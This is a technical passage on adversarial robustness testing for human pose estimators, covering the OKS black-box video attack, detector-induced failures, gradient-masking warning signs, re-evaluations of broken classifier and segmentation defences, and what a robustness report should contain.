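A top-down pose network only processes the people that the person detector finds. If an attack makes the detector miss 30% of them, the system's average precision cannot exceed about 70 on the 100-point scale, even if the pose network places every joint perfectly. A badly placed box that cuts off a man's legs above the knee leaves 4 of his 17 keypoints outside the crop, so his OKS cannot rise much above 13/17, or 0.76. Testing the pose network on crops made from annotated boxes misses both failures.

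### The OKS Attack

The OKS Attack by Mroczek and Kepski treats a video pose system as a single unit, submitting frames and reading the resulting poses without access to the detector or the pose network. It adapts *IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021), a method designed for object trackers, which follow one target through a video with a box. *IoU Attack* measures damage by the loss of overlap between the boxes predicted on the clean and perturbed frames. Box overlap is a poor measure for poses because a network can swap a person's left and right legs without changing the box around her. OKS, the average keypoint similarity, falls when this happens.

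```
for each frame I[t]:
    P ← pose predicted on the clean frame
    H ← I[t] with strong random noise added
    X ← I[t] + 0.9 · (smoothed perturbation from frame t−1)
    repeat 15 times:
        draw 30 random changes to X that leave its
            distance from I[t] the same
        for each change:
            Q ← pose predicted on the changed frame
            score ← 0.9 · OKS(P, Q)
                  + 0.1 · OKS(clean pose from frame t−1, Q)
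        X ← the changed frame with the lowest score
        move X a short way towards H
        clip X to within 10 levels of I[t]
    carry X − I[t] forward to frame t+1
```

The random changes alter the pattern of the noise but not its overall strength, and the attack keeps the pattern that damages the pose most. The short move towards H then makes the perturbation slightly stronger. The first frame has no earlier pose, so its score uses only the first OKS term.

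The second OKS term compares the attacked pose with the clean pose from the previous frame, so it only rewards moving the skeleton away from where the person has just been. Mroczek and Kepski say that this term encourages temporal consistency, but nothing in the score makes the false skeleton move smoothly. AdvIT, which looks for disagreement between neighbouring frames, might therefore catch many of these attacks, although carrying the perturbation from one frame to the next could make the errors more consistent.

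An attack that makes 902 queries per frame must run the system about 81,000 times for a three-second clip at 30 frames a second. That is feasible for a stored video but hardly for a live camera.

### How much of the damage comes from the detector

Mroczek and Kepski tested the attack on Penn Action, a set of 2,326 sports videos covering 15 actions. Two of their four estimators are top-down systems, built on ResNet-50 and the lighter MobileNetV2, and the other two are single-stage YOLO-Pose models. For the top-down systems, they also measured the drop in OKS with the detector's boxes from the clean frames, and with the annotated boxes. The last three columns show how often a separate program correctly identified the action from the predicted poses.

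| Estimator | OKS lost, attacked boxes | Clean-frame boxes | True boxes | Action accuracy, clean | Attacked | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1316 | 0.0535 | 0.0411 | 79.03% | 72.85% | 78.06% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.1494 | 0.0852 | 0.0712 | 73.52% | 66.30% | 72.38% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.0802 (no separate detector) | – | – | 76.80% | 69.87% | 72.53% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.1151 (no separate detector) | – | – | 71.73% | 57.87% | 65.33% |

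Using the clean-frame boxes removes 59% of the loss for ResNet-50. If the detector's and the pose network's shares add up to the total loss, making the pose network completely robust would reduce the loss by 0.0535, to about 0.078. For MobileNetV2, 57% of the loss remains with clean-frame boxes, so the pose network accounts for more of the loss than the detector.

The shares may not add up. Mroczek and Kepski do not say whether they ran the attack again for the fixed-box settings. If they reused perturbations found against the full system, the search had probably favoured noise that made the detector fail. An attack on the pose network alone would then do more damage than the fixed-box columns show.

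The attack also raised the average number of lost detections per video from 4.91 to 16.32 for ResNet-50 and from 8.63 to 21.6 for MobileNetV2. The clean counts differ, so either the two systems used different detectors or the count includes unreliable poses as well as missed people.

The experiment's method of selecting a person makes the system look more robust than it would be in use. Penn Action labels one person per video, and the software selects the detected box that overlaps most with that person's true box. A deployed system has no true box, so it might choose the largest or most confident detection, and an attacker could then make it follow a spectator. Selecting by the true box also means that detecting people who aren't there usually doesn't lower these scores.

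### From wrong poses to wrong actions

Action accuracy fell by 6.18 to 13.86 percentage points under the attack. Random noise with the same query and perturbation budgets caused a drop about a sixth as large for the two top-down systems, but 46% as large for YOLO-Pose S and 62% as large for YOLO-Pose M. Much of the damage to these single-stage models therefore doesn't require a guided search.

Accuracy understates how often the predicted action changes. The paper gives the average OKS for all videos, for those whose predicted action changed, and for those whose predicted action stayed the same. For ResNet-50, these averages imply that the attack changed the predicted action in about 19% of videos, while accuracy fell by 6 points. About two thirds of the changes must have either replaced one wrong action with another or cancelled out, with one video's prediction becoming wrong and another's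 becoming right. The same calculation gives about 11% of videos for random noise, which lowered accuracy by only one point.

In the videos whose predicted action changed, ResNet-50 lost more OKS under attack than in the others (0.199 against 0.116), but MobileNetV2 lost slightly less (0.123 against 0.134). Mroczek and Kepski's statement that poses degrade substantially more in the changed videos therefore holds for ResNet-50 but not for MobileNetV2. Both estimators were less accurate on the changed videos even before the attack, with MobileNetV2 scoring a clean OKS of 0.47 on them against 0.76 on the others. A weak clean prediction may contribute as much to the change in predicted action as the extra damage does.

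The experiment used only a random 35% of the test set, and the YOLO-Pose percentages are consistent with a sample of 375 videos. With a sample of that size, the 6-point drop for ResNet-50 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The action recogniser was also off-the-shelf, and one trained on Penn Action might react differently to the same poses.

The perturbations are also fairly strong. Structural similarity to the clean frames was only 0.68 to 0.71, where 1 means identical. The published image-quality figures imply that pixel values typically changed by about 8 levels, and many viewers in the study by Shah and colleagues could see changes of that size.

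### Several people in one photograph

Shah and colleagues attacked two multi-person systems on the first thousand COCO validation images. Before the attack, the bottom-up HigherHRNet had an average precision of 63.04, and a top-down HRNet with a Faster R-CNN detector had 70.50. The table shows the share of average precision left after ten attack steps, and how many people each system reported per image. The images contain 2.29 people on average.

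| ε | Bottom-up, precision kept | People reported | Top-down, precision kept | People reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 2.04 | 100% | 6.57 |
| 1 | 7.84% | 21.02 | 52.48% | 9.73 |
| 2 | 2.62% | 46.71 | 29.50% | 10.89 |
| 4 | 1.16% | 94.15 | 14.75% | 11.95 |
| 8 | 0.65% | 119.01 | 6.95% | 12.29 |

Adversarial perturbations that most viewers cannot see make HigherHRNet almost useless. Shah and colleagues conclude that multi-person systems are more vulnerable than single-person ones because they can fail both at finding people and at placing joints. That is plausible, but the single-person systems were scored with more forgiving metrics, so the percentages cannot be compared directly.

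The table does not show that top-down systems are more robust than bottom-up ones. The attack on HigherHRNet targeted both its joint heatmaps and the tags that group joints into people, while the attack on the top-down system targeted only the person detector. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the top-down result is therefore a lower bound on the damage. Ten steps were also too few to break the single-person networks fully, and may have been too few for the person detector.

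Comparisons under natural corruptions can be unfair in the same way. Wang and colleagues, who proposed AdvMix, report that a top-down HRNet keeps 71% of its clean score on corrupted COCO images and HigherHRNet keeps 59%. But they gave the top-down networks the same published person boxes for every corruption, so snow or blur could not make the detector miss anyone. HigherHRNet had to find the people in the corrupted images. A full top-down system would probably keep less than 71%.

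### How invented people lower the score

Under attack, both systems detected human skeletons in a photograph of giraffes where they had originally detected nobody. Whether such false detections lower average precision depends on their confidence scores.

Suppose a photograph contains two people, and the system places all their joints correctly with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. An attack leaves these predictions unchanged but adds eight invented people. If the invented people have a confidence of 0.3, average precision stays at 1, because both real people rank above them. If their confidence is 0.85, the second real person ranks tenth, where precision is 2/10, and average precision falls to about 0.6. If their confidence is 0.95, all eight rank above the real people, and average precision falls to 0.2. These values follow COCO's code, which replaces the precision at each recall level with the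 highest value reached at that level or beyond.

This also explains how the clean top-down system could report nearly three times as many people as the images contain and still score 70.50. Most of the extra people must have had low confidence. COCO's evaluation counts only the 20 most confident people in each image, so when a system reports 119, false detections with high confidence can push real people out of the evaluation.

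The number of detections is not a reliable measure of damage on its own, because missed people and false detections cancel out. After a single-step attack with a budget of 32, HigherHRNet produced 1.90 detections per image, close to its figure on clean images, but its average precision fell to 32% of its clean value. A report should count missed people and false detections separately, using the deployed software's confidence threshold.

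### Attacking through the crop

Once the bounding box is fixed, resizing is a weighted sum of pixels, so an attack can compute an exact gradient through it, as it does through a blur. Cropping and resizing are therefore a smaller obstacle than Shah and colleagues suggested when they called them "non-differentiable" and left a joint attack on the detector and pose network to future work.

The choice of box has no useful gradient. The detector discards candidates below a confidence threshold, then keeps the best of each overlapping group, and a tiny change to the image usually changes neither decision. At every step, the attack can run the real selection on the current image, then treat the chosen box as fixed while it computes the gradient.

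Tests should add the perturbation to the photograph, because an attack on the crop can make changes that an attacker who controls only the photograph could not. If a person occupies 64 by 48 pixels and the software enlarges the crop to 256 by 192, the attacker controls 9,216 values in the photograph, but an attack on the crop could set 147,456 independently. Where two people's boxes overlap, separate attacks on the two crops can also require different changes to the same pixel of the photograph.

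Skipping the crop also distorts tests with transferred perturbations. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that tests on image classifiers often omit the target's resizing and cropping, and that attacks are less effective when these steps are included. A white-box attacker can account for these steps when computing the perturbation, but an attacker without access to the system cannot know them exactly.

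Resizing can also help an attacker. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes how an attacker can alter a large image so that it looks unchanged at full size but turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. This is possible when shrinking ignores most pixels. Plain bilinear resizing reads four pixels for each output pixel, so shrinking a person to a quarter of their height and width uses only 4 of every 16 pixels. An attacker who may change only a few pixels can put all the changes there. If the limit is instead on how much each pixel may change, resizing cannot amplify the perturbation.

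### An end-to-end attack

The attack has to deal with each step of the system according to whether a gradient can pass through it.

| Step | Useful gradient? | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's scores and box positions | Yes | Targets them directly |
| Confidence threshold and removal of overlapping boxes | No | Runs the real step and targets all candidate boxes |
| Cropping and resizing | Yes, with the box fixed | Computes the gradient through the crop and selects the box again at each step |
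| Pose network and mirrored copy | Yes | Targets the averaged heatmaps |
| Choosing the highest heatmap cell | No | Uses the margin between true and false peaks |
| Grouping joints in a bottom-up system | Mostly no | Targets the heatmaps and the grouping tags |
| Choosing or tracking a person in video | Usually no | Runs the real step and scores its output |

To make the detector miss someone, the attack must lower the scores of all the candidate boxes around her. If it lowers only the best one, the next best takes its place. A suitable loss to maximise is

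L_miss = −Σ_c max(s_c − τ + m, 0)

where c runs over the candidate boxes that overlap the person, s_c is the detector's score for box c, τ is the confidence threshold and m is a small safety margin.

Hiding a person from the detector conflicts with misplacing their skeleton, because the pose network receives no crop without a box. The tester can run the two attacks separately and keep the image that lowers the final score more. A misplaced skeleton can lower average precision more than a missed person, because it leaves the person unmatched and also adds a wrong prediction to the ranking. For a fall alarm, a missed person may be the worse failure. A third attack should raise the scores of boxes in empty parts of the image, so that the system detects people who aren't there.

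A black-box search on the real system is a useful check on the gradients. The search can start from the gradient attack's images, try random changes as the OKS Attack does, and score each one against the annotations. If it soon finds much lower scores, the gradient attack probably has a fault or needs more steps. BPDA can help with any other step that blocks gradients. It runs the real step in the forward pass and computes the gradient through a simpler substitute.

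Video tests need to use whole clips, with the software's own tracking running, because an error in one frame can change where the software searches in the next. The trackers attacked by Jia and colleagues search near the target's last known position. On a standard set of tracking videos, one of them, SiamRPN++, lost its target 51 times on clean video, 78 times with random noise and 250 times under attack. Its accuracy while tracking fell only from 0.602 to 0.568. Pose software that crops around the previous frame's pose instead of running the detector again could fail in the same way, and a test on separate frames would not reveal it.

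### Which results to report

The tester should compute a new attack for each row below. Otherwise, the scores with fixed boxes may come from perturbations designed mainly to fool the detector.

| Boxes | Attack aimed at | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| True | Pose network | The pose network alone |
| Detected on clean images | Pose network | The pose network with ordinary box errors |
| Detected on attacked images | Person detector | The damage possible through the detector |
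| Detected on attacked images | Detector and pose network | The whole system |

Each row also needs a score on clean images, measured with the same kind of box. A pose defence that does well in the first two rows and badly in the last two leaves the detector open to attack. The tester should also run the attacked images from the first three rows through the full system. If any of these sets of images lowers the system's score more than the joint attack does, the joint attack is too weak.

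For video, the report should also give the number of frames in which the system loses the person and the longest run of consecutive lost frames. A fall alarm may still work when it loses ten scattered frames but not when it loses ten in a row. If another program uses the poses, the report should give that program's accuracy and the share of its outputs that change under attack, next to the same figures for random noise of equal strength.

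## Checking whether a robustness result can be believed

When a defended estimator keeps most of its score under attack, either the defence works or the attack has failed. A few extra runs can often show which, because some results should not occur if the attack is working. Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that are common in defences with masked gradients. In three, a simpler attack does better than the main attack, which should beat it. The other two concern the effect of increasing the budget.

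### Signs of a failed attack

If FGSM does more damage than a hundred steps of PGD, then PGD is stuck. Both attacks have the same budget, so PGD could have reached the image that FGSM found and should have ended with one at least as harmful. FGSM was often the stronger attack in the paper that introduced one classifier defence, which repairs each image before labelling it. That paper reported an accuracy of 51.02%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, cut this to 3.7% by using 1,000 steps and averaging gradients from the intermediate stages of the repair. The same check works for a pose estimator if both attacks are run on the same people with the same loss. PGD should do at least as much damage on average, though FGSM may do more on a few people by luck.

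A black-box or transferred attack should not beat a white-box one either, because a white-box attacker can use any perturbation that a black-box attacker finds. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which proposes a form of adversarial training called DDC-AT, reports a case where a transferred attack did. On Pascal VOC, a two-step white-box attack lowered one DDC-AT network's mean intersection over union (mIoU) only from 76.0 to 75.6, while a two-step attack computed on a different network lowered it to 61.5. With four or six steps, the white-box attack was stronger.

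The test needs both perturbations transferred from a closely related pose network and a black-box search on the defended system. Transferred perturbations alone are not enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

k-Winners-Take-All is a defence that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the output jump at the slightest change to the image, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to how the output changes nearby. The paper that proposed it claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version, after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. On a pose estimator, this attack would take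 two million gradient computations per person, more than the base attack needs for the whole MPII validation set, but it would still be practical for a few dozen people.

A very large budget should bring the score close to zero. With a budget of 128 levels, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so a deterministic estimator must return the same pose for all of them. With 255 levels, the attacker can substitute any other photograph, including one whose predicted pose gets every joint wrong. If the measured score stays well above zero at 255, the attack is failing to find perturbations that certainly exist. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this problem in a defence for handwritten digits. The attacks in the paper that proposed the defence failed to bring accuracy to zero even with a budget of half the range from black to white, which is enough to turn every digit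 into the same grey square.

The score should also fall steadily as the budget grows, which a tester can check on the plot of score against budget for the base attack. But an attack can pass both budget tests and still be weak at small budgets. In segmentation, Croce and colleagues saw attacks stall at the intended budget even though larger budgets drove accuracy to zero. They concluded that the gradients were usable but the search was getting stuck. To address this, they ran the first 30% of the steps at twice the real budget, the next 30% at one and a half times the real budget, and the last 40% at the real budget, starting from the previous result clipped to that budget. For the same total number of steps, this beat both one long run and three restarts in almost every case. A tester could add it to the base attack by changing only the clipping limit.

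Random noise should do far less damage than a gradient attack, because most of its effect on the network cancels out. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget, and treat it as a bad sign if any are adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. For pose, a tester can change every pixel value by +ε or −ε at random, repeat this for as many network runs as the attack used, and keep the worst result for each person. The black-box search by Mroczek and Kepski is probably a weak attack on YOLO-Pose M, because random noise did more than half as much damage as the search did.

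When a defence makes random choices, a tester who tries many random perturbations of an image should also submit the clean image the same number of times, as a control. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a digit classifier below 50% with random perturbations and a few thousand restarts. They then found that the classifier also mislabelled unperturbed images in 5–10% of runs, because its own random draws made its scores unstable. The perturbations had contributed little, and submitting the same clean image repeatedly would eventually have caused an error too.

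The warning sign most likely to appear in pose estimation is a score that keeps falling with more steps or restarts. This can happen without masked gradients, because the attack may have stopped too early, as ten-step attacks did on the undefended hourglass networks. A convergence plot shows whether more steps would lower the score, but the tester has to redraw the base attack's plot for the defended system, since a defence can slow an attack down. For restarts, she can plot the worst score so far against the number of restarts. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack often lowers accuracy by 10% or more.

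### Passing all the tests

Some papers treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs miss some cases of masking, particularly in defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues gave a similar warning when they published the list.

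The Odds are Odd shows how a defence can fail without obvious signs. It proposes a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores change, assuming that they change more for attacked images than for clean ones. The paper claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8, and Tramèr and colleagues found no clear signs of a problem in the evaluation. They noticed that PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, which makes the attack easier to detect. To keep the confidence ordinary, they chose a clean image of another class and perturbed the attacked image until the classifier's scores for the two matched. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they averaged the score-matching loss over random noise, the detector caught none.

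A pose version of the attack would copy the network's heatmaps for a different clean photograph. It would be a sensible test for any detector that checks the heatmaps' shape or their stability under noise.

### Broken classifier defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences. They broke six completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The other two, which did not rely on masked gradients, were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, and a variant kept 15% at about half that budget. Mądry and colleagues had also tested for all five signs themselves.

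Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation for every new image, either to repair the image or to adjust the network. All nine were less accurate under attack than their papers had reported. The table shows five of them, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The fourth column gives the same network's accuracy under attack without the added defence.

| Defence | Claimed | Re-tested | Network alone | Running time |
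|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Several of these defences look worse once the fourth column is taken into account. With SODEF, the network's re-tested accuracy is 52.2%, which is lower than its accuracy without the defence. Four of the nine defences weakened a network that was already robust. k-Winners-Take-All did more damage, reducing an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack to almost zero. A tester who combines smoothing with an adversarially trained pose estimator should therefore also attack that estimator without the smoothing.

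The Anti-adversary defence changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. This can't correct a wrong label, but it flattens the loss around the image, which leaves gradient attacks little gradient to use. Under a black-box attack that used only the final label and made 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. A pose defence could fail in the same way if it sharpens the heatmaps without moving their highest cells. The predicted joints would stay the same, but an attack on the heatmap values might be much less effective.

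The AID-purifier paper included an adaptive attack, but it was no more effective than the ordinary one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues regard this as a sign of a poor adaptive attack, because knowledge of the defence should help the attacker.

### Re-attacks on segmentation networks

Segmentation is the closest comparison for pose estimation because both kinds of network output a map, and an attacker has to spoil many predictions with one perturbation. DDC-AT is an especially useful case because its trained networks were public, so other groups could attack the same weights. The table covers one architecture, PSPNet, on Pascal VOC at a perturbation budget of about 8 levels.

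| Tested by | Attack | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* | PGD without random start, 2 steps | 75.6 |
| The same | 6 steps | 33.8 |
| *SegPGD* (2022) | PGD, 10 steps | 28.5 |
| The same | 20 steps | 19.0 |
| The same | 100 steps | 10.5 |
| Croce and colleagues | SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3 |
| The same | Worst of three attacks, 300 steps each | 0.0 |

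The original paper reports that going from 6 attack steps to 10 or 20 changed the results by no more than 2.5%, and concludes that the attack had converged. *SegPGD* found a drop of more than nine points between 10 and 20 steps. The two papers' absolute scores need not match, because the original figures are averages over repeated training runs that differed noticeably. But *SegPGD*'s scores at 10 and 20 steps come from the same released network, so the drop shows that the attack had not converged. Croce and colleagues also found that the network labelled just 0.2% of pixels correctly at a budget of only 2 levels.

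Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on 22 networks trained to be robust and kept the most harmful result for each image. They were suspicious of DDC-AT and similar methods partly because the reported robustness came with almost no loss of clean accuracy, whereas making a classifier robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. DDC-AT's robustness again fell to zero, as did that of every other network trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked.

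One of these methods, SegPGD-AT, had a reported mIoU of 13.0 on the Cityscapes street scenes after 100 PGD steps, using a PSPNet trained on three-step attacks. Halmosi and colleagues measured 0.01, on a network they had to train themselves because the original weights were not available. Their version seems faithful to the original on Cityscapes. On Pascal VOC, however, its clean score was far below an ordinary network's, whereas the published version's had nearly matched it, so the Pascal VOC result is weaker evidence against the original. Anyone who adds clean images when training a pose network should still check that the network is robust, since batches split evenly between clean and adversarial images failed so consistently here.

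Training only on attacked images gave better figures, but some were misleading. On Pascal VOC, one PSPNet trained this way labelled 79% of pixels correctly on clean images and 46% under attack. Because 74% of the pixels are background, a program that labelled every pixel as background would score 74% under any attack.

The networks that Croce and colleagues trained from robust backbones held up much better. At a budget of 8, they reported an mIoU of 34.6 for the smaller network, and Halmosi and colleagues got 32.8 with slightly different image sizes. Both figures pool the pixels of all images before computing the overlap for each class. When Halmosi and colleagues instead computed the overlap within each image and averaged over images, the network scored 74.1 on clean images and 13.2 under attack. It still segmented large objects well, and these dominate the pooled figure, but the attacks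 erased small objects such as distant birds.

PCKh could hide a similar weakness because it pools joints from everyone. An estimator might still locate the joints of large, clearly visible people but miss every joint of people who are small or partly hidden. The evaluation should report scores separately for small and large people, along with the share of people who have fewer than half their visible joints located correctly.

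Nobody seems to have re-attacked a published pose defence in this way. Recent pose research, including Mroczek and Kepski's, proposes new attacks on undefended estimators. The lack of broken pose defences is therefore not evidence that the published defences are sound.

### Why AutoAttack does not work on keypoints

AutoAttack is the usual benchmark for image classifiers. It combines three gradient attacks with a black-box attack, so a defence cannot pass just by masking its gradients to stop the first three. But it is designed for models that give one label per image. Its losses compare the score of the correct label with the scores of the others, and it counts an attack as successful once another label scores higher.

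A tester could treat each heatmap as a classifier whose labels are the 3,072 cells of a 64 by 48 grid. The cells next to the true one normally have the next-highest scores, so the attack would tend to move the peak only one cell, about four pixels in the crop. That would count as a success even though the joint would usually still be correct under PCKh. The tester would also have to decide how many of a person's 17 joints must be wrong for the attack to succeed, since one is too few for most purposes and all 17 may be unreachable.

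Another problem is AutoAttack's default, noted by Croce, Gowal and colleagues, of returning the original image when it finds no wrong label. This does no harm in a direct attack on a classifier, because the image counts as correct either way. For a pose estimator, it could throw away a perturbation that had misplaced nine of 17 joints.

AutoAttack can mislead even for classifiers if the tester takes the images it made against one model and uses them to test another. A network defended with SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack images made against the same network without SODEF, because most of those images were unaltered. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead used the perturbation with the highest loss for every image, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

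Parts of AutoAttack are still useful. Its main gradient method, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Croce and colleagues note that APGD works with any loss, so a tester can give it the margin loss from the base attack. The black-box part needs a search that queries the real pose software and scores each result with PCKh or OKS.

### An ensemble for pose

An attack ensemble for pose estimation should contain attacks that are likely to fail in different ways. A reasonable set is the base attack with its margin loss, a squared-error attack on every stack, a targeted attack towards a false pose, perturbations transferred from a closely related network, and a black-box search. Every gradient attack has to run through the whole defence. For a top-down system, the tester should add the attacks on the person detector.

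Results from Halmosi and colleagues show why a defence should be tested with several different attacks. On Cityscapes, a DDC-AT network had a per-image score of 49.6 on clean images and 45.3 under DAG, an older attack. Its score fell to 0.6 under an attack whose loss is based on the angle between the predicted and correct scores. A tester who used only DAG would have reported that the network was very robust. But on one of the more robust networks, five other attacks did more damage than the angle-based attack.

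Croce and colleagues left a black-box attack out of their segmentation ensemble because designing an effective one is a separate research problem. They acknowledge that the ensemble can therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients. A black-box attack is easier to add for pose estimation, because the search by Mroczek and Kepski already works on several kinds of estimator.

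For each person, the tester keeps the attacked image that leaves the fewest correct joints:

worst-case PCKh = Σₚ minₐ c(p, a) / Σₚ v(p)

Here c(p, a) is the number of joints of person p that are correct under attack a, and v(p) is the number of visible joints. Suppose two people have ten visible joints each. Attack A leaves 0 joints correct on the first person and 8 on the second, while attack B leaves 6 and 2. Either attack alone gives a PCKh of 40. An attacker who chooses the better attack for each person leaves 2 of the 20 joints correct, a PCKh of 10.

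The tester has to take the minimum over complete images. If attack A makes the estimator misplace a woman's arms and attack B makes it misplace her legs, taking the worst result for each joint would suggest that an attacker can make it misplace all four limbs at once, even though there may be no single image that does this. To find out how vulnerable wrists are, the tester should run a separate attack aimed at wrists.

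The same reasoning applies to photographs of several people, because everyone in a photograph shares one perturbation. If the attacker wants to spoil the whole scene, the tester should therefore keep the worst result for each photograph. Results per person are valid only if each person has a separate crop and attack, or if the attacker cares about one person at a time.

Average precision is harder because it ranks predictions from all the images together, so it can't be calculated by adding up a value for each image. Croce and colleagues faced this problem with mIoU and used a greedy search. The search starts with the single attack that gives the lowest overall score, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the score. Five to ten passes were usually enough. The method should also work for average precision, although recomputing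 the ranking after each switch takes longer.

When a defence is randomised, keeping the lowest of several scores selects partly for unlucky random draws, so the tester should choose the images with one set of draws and score them with a new set.

### Automating the attack

No fixed ensemble of attacks can cover every defence, so a person still has to study how the defence works and adapt the attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this work. They gave an AI agent the code of published defences and a set of simpler defences written like homework exercises. The agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

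These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do, since their coding ability has improved a great deal. An agent could be a cheap addition to an evaluation. If it breaks the defence, anyone can verify this from the attacked images. If it fails, that is weak evidence of robustness, because the agents found real defences harder to break than the exercises.

### A worked audit

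Suppose a paper claims that its defended estimator keeps a PCKh of 61 under a ten-step attack with a budget of 4. An auditor uses the code and weights to produce the following figures, all invented for this example.

| Test | PCKh |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 88 |
| White-box attack, 10 steps | 61 |
| White-box attack, 100 steps | 44 |
| Transferred attack | 39 |
| Worst result per person | 33 |

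The ten-step run reproduces the claim, so the auditor has the right model and scoring code. The relative score is 69%. Ninety more steps remove another 17 points, leaving 44, so the published attack had not converged. She should continue to 300 and 1,000 steps before drawing any conclusion from that score.

The transferred attack reveals a more serious problem, because it did more damage than the white-box attack without using any gradients from the defended system. She should first check that both attacks have the same budget and that the sample is large enough to rule out chance. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 200 people has a margin of error of about 4 points. Comparing the two attacks person by person gives a more precise answer.

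If the difference is real, the white-box attack is missing perturbations within its budget. The auditor can start it from the transferred images, so that it begins at 39 instead of 88. She should also look for steps in the defence that block gradients or make random choices, using a substitute gradient for the first kind and averaging gradients over several draws for the second. Another loss is also worth trying, since squared error can rise without moving a predicted joint.

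The last row combines the three attacks. If the transferred attack had been the most harmful for every person, the combined score would be 39. It is 33, so the white-box attacks damaged the pose estimates more for some people, even though they did less damage on average. The auditor can look at those people to find out why. They might, for instance, be the ones whose poses the substitute network gets wrong.

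Of these five figures, the audit should report 33 as the score under attack, next to the clean score of 88. This gives a relative score of 37.5%, a little over half of what the paper claimed. The audit should describe 33 as an upper limit and say that a transferred attack lowered the score more than the white-box attack did. If a repaired white-box attack later lowers the score to 20, the audit should report 20 instead. The auditor should also run the same ensemble on the undefended estimator, because 33 is an improvement only if the undefended score is lower.

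### What to report

Missing details have made several defences hard to check. Croce, Gowal and colleagues had to guess some undocumented settings of one defence, and their version was 34.5% accurate under the original attack, compared with the published 50%. They rebuilt another defence from its paper because they had no official code. A report on a pose defence should contain at least the following.

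- **Attacker:** the budget and its units, where the attacker adds the perturbation, what she knows, and how many queries she may make.
- **Scores:** clean and attacked scores for the defended and undefended estimators, the evaluation code, the number of people tested and the margin of error.
- **Attacks:** the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts for each attack, with its separate score and the worst result per person or photograph.
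- **Checks:** the plots of score against steps and against budget, and the results for one-step, transferred, black-box and random-noise attacks.
- **Adaptation:** how the attack handles each part of the defence, and which other attacks failed. Tramèr and colleagues point out that papers usually show only the final attack, so readers learn little about how to find one.
- **Files:** the code for the defence and the attacks, the trained weights, the random seeds and the attacked images. The images should be in a lossless format, because JPEG compression could weaken the perturbations.
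- **Compute:** the type of graphics card, the total hours, the number of gradient computations per person, and how much the defence slows down ordinary use. If cost forced the tester to use fewer steps or images, the report should say so.
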